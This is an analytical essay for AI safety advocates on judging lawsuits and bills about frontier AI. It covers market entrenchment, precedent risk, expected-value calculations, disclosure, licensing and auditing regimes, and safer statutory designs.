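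It also worked. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Carbon News reports that ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 if current policies continue.

The public gained along with DuPont largely because the treaty limited the harmful chemicals and left everyone free to choose a replacement. Electronics companies had cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and DuPont hoped to sell them a substitute. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) recounts that these companies developed other cleaning methods or stopped needing to clean the boards. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

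Governments could also count how much of each chemical companies made, and tighten the rules when they learned more. Some of DuPont's replacements still damaged the ozone layer a little, so Congress limited them in 1990. Other replacements, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. Congress also imposed a windfall tax on CFCs, which took some of the extra profit that producers would have earned as supplies shrank.

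Refrigerators were a partial exception. Greenpeace helped a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer build a model cooled by hydrocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer. By 1996, German manufacturers used hydrocarbon systems in 90 percent of the household market. Falkner explains that separate health and safety regulations largely kept these refrigerators out of the United States. This protected the incumbent chemical companies from a better product, and American manufacturers went on buying HFCs from them.

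AI developers have no counterpart to DuPont's replacement chemicals, so a developer that gains from a safety law will usually do so by selling more of the kind of product the law is meant to control. Inspectors also have no simple measure of AI danger, comparable to tonnes of a chemical. The closest equivalent would be a rule that sets a standard regulators can test, such as how hard a model's weights must be to steal, and lets each developer choose how to meet it.

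### When should entrenchment count against a law?

Entrenchment can improve safety if a single careless developer could cause the harm and the law keeps out developers that would otherwise have reached the frontier. The remaining developers must also have a reason not to race, such as a comfortable lead or an enforceable agreement, and a regulator must be able to inspect and stop them. In late 2026 the US government still had no published standard for deciding when to stop a model, so advocates who count entrenchment as a benefit are mostly relying on institutions that don't exist yet.

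Entrenchment should count as a harm to safety if the protected companies can use their position to weaken later rules, keep outside researchers from studying their models, or make a government too dependent on them to enforce the law. The harm is greatest if the law could leave one developer far ahead of all the others, and smaller if several leading developers of similar ability remain and outsiders can still study strong models.

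Often a law's effect on competition should count as neither good nor bad for safety. A law that stops only companies far behind the frontier may make products more expensive, but it changes little about who could cause or prevent a catastrophe. A rise in concentration that fades within months, as it did for most types of website vendor after the GDPR, isn't entrenchment. The leaders may also become entrenched whatever a safety law requires. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists ways incumbents can squeeze new labs, including control of computing and distribution, exclusive supply deals and bundling.

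When these conditions are unclear, it makes sense to treat entrenchment as a modest harm, because it is harder to reverse than having too many developers. A government can restrict some frontier developers within days if it decides there are too many, but a new competitor needs years and billions of dollars to catch up. Open-weight models are the exception, because their release can't be undone.

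## How should an advocate judge a legal tool before using it?

Treating entrenchment as a modest harm still leaves an advocate to decide whether to file a particular lawsuit or support a particular bill. Five questions help, in this order:

1. What rule would the action leave behind, in its most general form?
2. Who could use that rule next?
3. What would a loss leave behind?
4. How hard would the rule be to undo?
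5. What is the best alternative, including doing nothing?

The answers will often suggest a better version of the plan, not just a reason to drop it.

### Working through the questions

An advocacy group that thinks a developer has released a dangerous model might consider two lawsuits. The broad suit would ask a court to hold that releasing any frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. The narrow suit would argue that this developer misled its customers by skipping tests it had promised in its published safety plan.

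A rule stated in its most general form leaves out the company's name, the danger that prompted the action, and the good intentions of whoever asked for it. In that form, the rule behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic is that the Commerce Department may take a product off the American market by forbidding foreigners to use it. Someone could want Anthropic's models restricted and still object to that rule. The narrow suit would establish that customers can sue a company for breaking its own safety plan, but companies could protect themselves by writing vaguer plans.

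A rule can reach further than its official label suggests. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds that each can turn into another. If a disclosure law costs so much that few companies can comply, it limits who may develop AI, much as a license does. If officials must review an audit before a model's release, they are in effect licensing the model. An advocate should therefore describe what a rule makes people do rather than rely on its label.

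Imagining two readers helps an advocate see who could use the rule next. A hostile official will look for broad words such as "unsafe" and for powers to act without giving reasons. A large company's lawyers will look for exemptions and for reasoning they can quote in a different case. Morrison still thinks the consumers were right to bring the 1976 pharmacy case, but an electric utility was using the same doctrine within four years.

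Hostile governments may also respond by attacking the court. OpenGlobalRights' *Litigating rights carries risks as well as rewards* advises litigators to prepare for governments that want an excuse to weaken independent judges. In 2008 a regional court in southern Africa ruled for farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized, and Zimbabwe refused to comply. By 2012 the region's governments had suspended the court and decided that its successor would hear only disputes between states, so people with unrelated complaints also lost access.

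A lost case can set a precedent that lasts long after people stop caring about the original dispute. In 1982 police in Atlanta arrested Michael Hardwick in his own bedroom for having sex with another man. Prosecutors didn't pursue the charge, but he challenged Georgia's sodomy law, and in 1986 the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. The Court didn't overrule that decision for 17 years. ALT Advisory's *Strategic Litigation Toolkit* (2022), a guide for digital rights lawyers, uses the case to warn that one bad judgment can set a cause back by a generation.

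An ambitious case can also remove a legal option that more modest cases needed. In 2018 a lawyer in Australia tried to prosecute Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's foreign minister, for crimes against humanity. Australia's High Court ruled that only the attorney-general could bring such charges, which also ruled out private prosecutions of less prominent suspects.

Losing a case occasionally helps the cause. *Why should you consider bringing strategic litigation?*, by the children's rights organization CRIN, notes that a clearly unjust defeat may win support. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter had complained too late about being paid less than men, and Congress changed the law two years later. But this requires a legislature willing to act, so the chance of a helpful loss is a poor reason to bring a weak case.

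How hard a rule is to undo depends partly on its form. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, while an agency usually has to explain a change of rule and take public comments. Repealing a federal statute usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. A constitutional ruling lasts until the Supreme Court overrules it or the country amends the Constitution. The difficulty also depends on who would defend the rule, since companies that profit from it will lobby to keep it.

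When rules are easy to undo, opponents can also undo the good ones. Mehta cites the federal council that decides which financial firms need extra supervision. It tightened its approach in 2023 and in 2026 proposed reversing part of that change.

An advocate looking for alternatives should also consider laws that aren't about AI. In 2023 researchers reported that chatbots had given students without scientific training useful pointers toward causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that inspecting laboratories and suppliers of genetic material might prevent more harm than restricting language models. Models have improved a lot since then, so the comparison needs repeating. But anyone proposing an AI rule against biological weapons should be able to explain what it would prevent that better control of laboratories would not.

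### Putting numbers on the choice

The expected value of a legal action is roughly

pD + pW + (1 − p)L

where p is the chance of winning, D is the direct safety gain from winning, and W and L are the values of the rule left by a win or a loss. W and L are negative if the rule would do more harm than good. The units are arbitrary, but they must be the same for every option. Here are some illustrative figures for the two lawsuits:

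| Suit | p | D | W | L | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.3 | 10 | −4 | −6 | −2.4 |
| Narrow | 0.5 | 6 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 |

For the broad suit, the sum is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × (−6) = −2.4. W is −4 because a win might discourage useful open-weight research and lead Congress to protect the whole industry from lawsuits, as it protected vaccine makers. L is worse, at −6, because every developer would cite a ruling that frontier AI is not abnormally dangerous. If the narrow suit failed, the court might hold that safety plans are too vague to enforce, which would do less damage.

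The ranking depends on the estimates. The broad suit breaks even at a 50 percent chance of winning and beats the narrow one above 62.5 percent. If a loss would leave no harmful rule, the broad suit scores 1.8 and is the better choice even with a 30 percent chance of winning. If a loss would still leave the harmful rule, D would have to rise from 10 to more than 23 to make the broad suit the better choice at that chance. The group's lawyers should therefore spend more time working out what rule a loss would leave than refining their estimate of the benefits.

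A statute usually has to survive both a legislature and a court. Suppose a transparency bill has a 50 percent chance of passing and, if it passes, an 80 percent chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. It would be worth 5 if it survived and −6 if a court struck it down, and nothing if it never passed. Its expected value is

0.5 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−6)) = 1.4.

Now suppose its sponsors add an ambitious section that raises the benefit to 6 but lowers the chance of surviving in court to 60 percent. The value falls to 0.6. California took this kind of risk when it put Scope 3 emissions in the same law as Scope 1 and 2.

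Waiting can be worth less than zero. If there is a 50 percent chance that another group will file the broad suit while the advocate waits, waiting is worth −1.2. Filing the narrow suit is then worth 2.7 more than waiting, provided that it persuades the other group not to file the broad one.

The figures in the formula are guesses, so it makes sense to try a range for each one. If plausible values give both positive and negative answers, the result is inconclusive. People who bring a case also tend to be optimistic about its chances, so someone outside the campaign should estimate p.

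An advocate who thinks the suit might prevent a disaster could set D at 1,000, which would give the broad suit a value of about 295 and make every legal risk look trivial. But if preventing a disaster is worth that much, a ruling that blocks later safety laws should count as a loss of far more than 6. All four estimates need to be based on the same view of the danger.

A single total also hides judgments about what matters. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that measures how strongly a proposal emphasizes each of five goals, including safety, civil rights and competition, but not whether the proposal is good. They argue that no such method is neutral, and that whoever builds one should show the weights so that others can dispute them. An advocate could similarly keep safety and competition in separate columns. Carvão and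 colleagues also warn that commercial chatbots' assessments of bills vary with the prompt and the model, so an advocate who gets scores from a chatbot still needs to debate them.

### Will the rule work at all?

The direct gain from a legal tool depends on whether companies can comply with the rule and officials can enforce it. Even disclosure, which looks easiest, was hard for the US government. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish lists of their own uses of AI. Guha and colleagues report that at most half of the agencies with known uses did so, and that smaller agencies found it harder. The border agency at first left out its face scanning because it didn't classify the scanning as AI.

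Guha and colleagues think disclosure works best if people can understand the information, act on it and check it. American food labels often fail the last test. Regulators rarely took samples, so by 1994 federal auditors expected the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels to depend largely on the food industry. For AI, Guha and colleagues would rather have companies disclose how a system performs than what data they trained it on. Meta, for example, trained one model on carefully chosen scientific writing, and it still produced false science. On this view, SB 53's safety reports, if somebody can verify them, are more useful than AB 2013's data summaries.

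Disclosure can also reduce competition. In one study, gasoline stations that had to publish their prices competed less, especially in poorer areas, because they could coordinate more easily.

Registration means reporting a system to the government rather than to the public. It gives officials information they lack, but they still have to decide which models to cover, and a model's size is an imperfect guide to its danger. They could also receive more registrations than they can handle, while the developers they most need to hear from might not register.

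Licensing is harder still because officials must decide in advance what counts as safe. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Developers also update their models often, so officials must decide which updates need a new license. The FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, has been exploring plans that let manufacturers make agreed kinds of changes without applying again. A licensing law can also miss companies it should cover. A 2023 Senate bill would have licensed only platforms with very large user bases, which would have left out OpenAI until ChatGPT became popular.

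A company being audited may control the auditor. The hiring software company HireVue announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have limited what the auditors examined, and it required readers of the audit to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, created its own tool for bias audits and then lobbied for the New York City law that made such audits compulsory.

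Guha and colleagues suggest an oversight board for AI auditors, like the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron fraud. Research has found that the accounting board's inspections improve audits, though the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it inspected for 2022. Guha and colleagues would also start with incident reporting, which takes little expertise to set up and lets officials learn about dangers that developers often notice first. They advise against one agency for all AI, since at least eight agencies already regulate parts of it. The frontier bills of December 2026 avoid much of this overlap by giving the Commerce Department authority over frontier models only.

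### Safer designs and what they cost

A federal floor lets states correct what Congress gets wrong, but developers must then follow several sets of rules, and the bill may lose votes.

Sunset clauses limit how long a mistake lasts. Suppose a bad rule does one unit of harm a year and has a 10 percent chance of repeal each year. On average, it will do 10 units of harm, or about 4 if it expires after five years without being renewed. But a sunset clause can also end a good rule. The federal ban on many semiautomatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004. Congress also meant the nuclear industry's liability cap to last ten years, but has repeatedly renewed it.

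An organized industry can often get a rule it likes renewed and block the renewal of one it dislikes. Advocates should therefore put expiry dates on companies' protections, such as a safe harbor or a ceiling on state law. For companies' duties, a scheduled review is safer. Mehta would review his proposed incident-report form at least once a year, with a faster route for new dangers. Without a process like this, safety staff can end up like the fictional researcher in the forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, whose manager tells her to get the model through legally required checks that everyone knows are out of date when she wants to work on a problem she thinks matters more.

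A bill that doesn't grandfather existing products avoids a cutoff date like the one in tobacco law, but current sellers will oppose it and regulators will start with a backlog. The backlog should be manageable for frontier AI because there are few frontier models and developers replace them quickly.

Scaling duties to a company's size or its models' capability protects small developers, but it gives companies a threshold to lobby over. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the compute thresholds in Europe's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A capability test tracks danger more closely than a size test, but it depends on evaluations that are still imperfect.

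If a regulator publishes its criteria, newcomers know what they must prove and favoritism is easier to notice. But companies can train their models to pass a known test, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish. The regulator can publish the abilities it tests and the passing standard while keeping the questions secret.

Court review limits what a hostile official can do, but it takes time and favors developers that can afford long cases. It also requires judges to weigh technical and perhaps classified evidence. Allowing a brief halt before any hearing would reduce the danger from delay.

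Independent evaluators are another protection, but their cost will burden small developers most, and the quality of their work depends on how much access they get. Mehta would count one hour of testing with access to a model's weights as equal to five hours through an ordinary public interface, though he calls these figures placeholders. In his response groups, staff on loan from AI labs would have to step aside when they had a conflict of interest.

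An advocate doesn't need all of these protections in every bill. If the main worry is a hostile official, published criteria and court review matter most. If it is a large company's lawyers, it makes more sense to resist grandfathering and put expiry dates on exemptions.

### If the tool is a lawsuit

ALT Advisory asks litigators to decide what they want to achieve before they decide to sue, and to consider questions such as whether the timing is right and whether the suit would hinder other efforts. It also warns that lawyers whose funding commits them to bring cases may file before a case is ready. People who fund AI safety suits should therefore let lawyers return the money or spend it on something else.

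The choice of plaintiff affects which facts the court sees and who controls the case. The law professor Derrick Bell observed that civil rights lawyers in the American South wanted integrated schools, while many of the Black parents they represented wanted better schools for their children. Similarly, a family suing over a chatbot may want compensation and privacy, while an advocacy group wants a public ruling. In the United States the client decides whether to settle, so the family and the group need to discuss settlement before filing. It can help to have an organization sue alongside an individual, though in federal court the organization must show that it or one of its members has suffered an injury.

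*Litigation Strategy*, an encyclopedia article, calls the choice of court the most important strategic decision in constitutional litigation. A plaintiff can sometimes choose between state and federal court, or between a judge and a jury. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld France's ban on face veils. Four years later the UN Human Rights Committee, a more favorable body, found that the ban had violated two women's rights, but the earlier judgment weakened the finding's effect.

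A state court has an advantage for a risky AI case because its ruling on state law doesn't bind other states. This brings both W and L closer to zero, so a state court is most useful if the plaintiff fears a bad rule more than she wants a good one. But CRIN points out that in some legal systems a case may have little impact unless it reaches the highest court. The plaintiff also doesn't fully control which court decides the case, because a defendant can sometimes move it to federal court and whoever loses can appeal.

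Narrow legal grounds limit the damage from a loss in the same way. The e-cigarette companies that beat the FDA in the Fifth Circuit won on procedure, so the court didn't have to decide whether the agency's standard was right. But after such a win, the agency can correct its procedure and reach the same decision.

A well-chosen remedy can achieve some of what a broad ruling would. ALT Advisory describes an Italian case in which a court found Deliveroo's system for ranking riders discriminatory and ordered the company to publish part of the judgment on its website and in a national newspaper. A plaintiff in an AI case could ask the court to order the developer to publish its test results, which would help people outside the case without creating a new legal doctrine.

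CRIN's *Children's Rights Guide to Strategic Litigation* covers ways for people who aren't parties to take part in a case, such as filing a friend-of-the-court brief. A brief costs much less than a lawsuit, and it may be the only option once a company has chosen the case, as xAI did. It may be most useful for offering judges a narrower reason for the result they already favor. But the people who file it can't settle the case or decide whether to appeal, and the judges may ignore them.

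Settlement changes the calculation because it usually leaves no binding rule. Suppose the broad suit has a 40 percent chance of settling for changes worth 3, and otherwise keeps its value of −2.4. Its expected value rises to

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2.4) = −0.24.

This is slightly optimistic. The developer will be most eager to settle when it expects to lose, so the suits that reach judgment will tend to be weaker than average. A company that settles will also usually want secrecy. ALT Advisory notes that making an opponent answer questions on the record can be valuable even without a win, and a plaintiff who agrees to seal the evidence loses that benefit.

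### Five AI tools compared

The table applies the five questions to the main tools that AI safety advocates have used or considered.

| Tool | Rule in general form | Who could use it next | What a loss would leave | How hard to undo | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency statute | Companies must publish facts about their products | Officials who want disclosures on political topics | A First Amendment ruling against similar laws | Easy to amend, though a constitutional ruling would last | Confidential incident reports to a regulator |
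| Release license | Nobody may release a powerful model without permission | An official who favors one company; incumbents who help write the test | Little if the bill fails; perhaps a ruling that weights are speech if a court strikes it down | Hard once an agency and license holders depend on it | A power to stop particular models, with published criteria |
| Strict liability | Developers pay for harm even if they were careful | Plaintiffs suing open-weight developers; an industry asking for immunity | A ruling that AI is not abnormally dangerous | Legislatures can change it, perhaps too far | Liability without proof of carelessness for severe harms only |
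| Copyright suit | Training on protected works requires permission | Owners of large collections; developers rich enough to buy licenses | A fair use ruling, which does little harm to safety | Hard without Congress or the Supreme Court | A safety rule, with a separate size-based license for creators |
| Emergency export order | Officials may withdraw a model without a hearing | Any later administration, against any developer | A ruling that limits export powers | Easy to cancel, but the example remains | A limited emergency power with quick court review |

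The transparency statute is the best of these tools if it only requires companies to disclose facts about their own models. Its direct benefit is modest, because publishing a danger doesn't remove it, but the statute gives a hostile official little power and makes other tools work better.

Strict liability could change developers' behavior more, but its effects depend heavily on insurance rules and on how courts treat open weights. A statute limited to severe harms is safer than a lawsuit that would require a judge to invent the whole system, because legislators can both exempt small projects and set insurance requirements.

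A release license could do more good and more harm. It is worth considering if the main danger comes from models that nobody can withdraw once released, and if Congress publishes the criteria and gives applicants a quick route to a judge. If regulators had broad discretion and used secret tests, the license would formalize what worried people about the government's conduct in 2026.

The copyright suit does badly as a safety measure because D is close to zero. The formula then reduces to pW + (1 − p)L, so the suit is worth bringing for safety only if the legal rule itself would help, and a rule that favors rich developers mostly doesn't. This calculation leaves out creators' own reasons to sue.

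An emergency export order is the only one of the five legal tools that can work within days. If a model is about to cause serious harm and no statute covers it, advocates may reasonably support an order despite the precedent it would set. They should then ask the government to publish its reasons for the order, set an end date for it and seek proper authority from Congress.

### Does this caution favor doing nothing?

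Any law could help somebody unpleasant, so an advocate who keeps asking these questions might never act. Inaction also suits many established companies. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak regulation or none, rather than rules that were too strict. Waiting also leads to what Carvão and colleagues call the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can still change a technology's course early on, when they don't know its effects, but by the time they know, change has become difficult.

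The objection is a fair one against anyone who treats every legal risk as a reason to stop. An advocate can avoid this mistake by asking the same questions about doing nothing. Before June 2026, Congress had passed no law on when the government could stop a model's release. This left officials room to improvise with export controls, which also set a precedent. Similarly, a critic who says a bill would entrench large developers should explain who will lead the market without it.

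An advocate can worry about entrenching incumbents and still support some regulation. The blog post *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024) argues that rules should favor newcomers because spreading power over AI seems safer, but it also supports independent auditing of frontier labs. Guha and colleagues warn against rushing into heavy regulation but would still start incident reporting. How much rules should favor newcomers depends on whether concentration makes AI more dangerous, but incident reporting is useful either way.

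Improving a bill can also take too long. Suppose a bill is worth 3 now, and two more years of work would raise that to 4. If each year without the law subtracts 1, the better bill is worth only 2, and supporters should pass the one they have. They should wait only if the flaw would be hard to fix later, as a ceiling on state law might be. If a regulator can correct the flaw, as with a reporting form, they should settle for a scheduled review.
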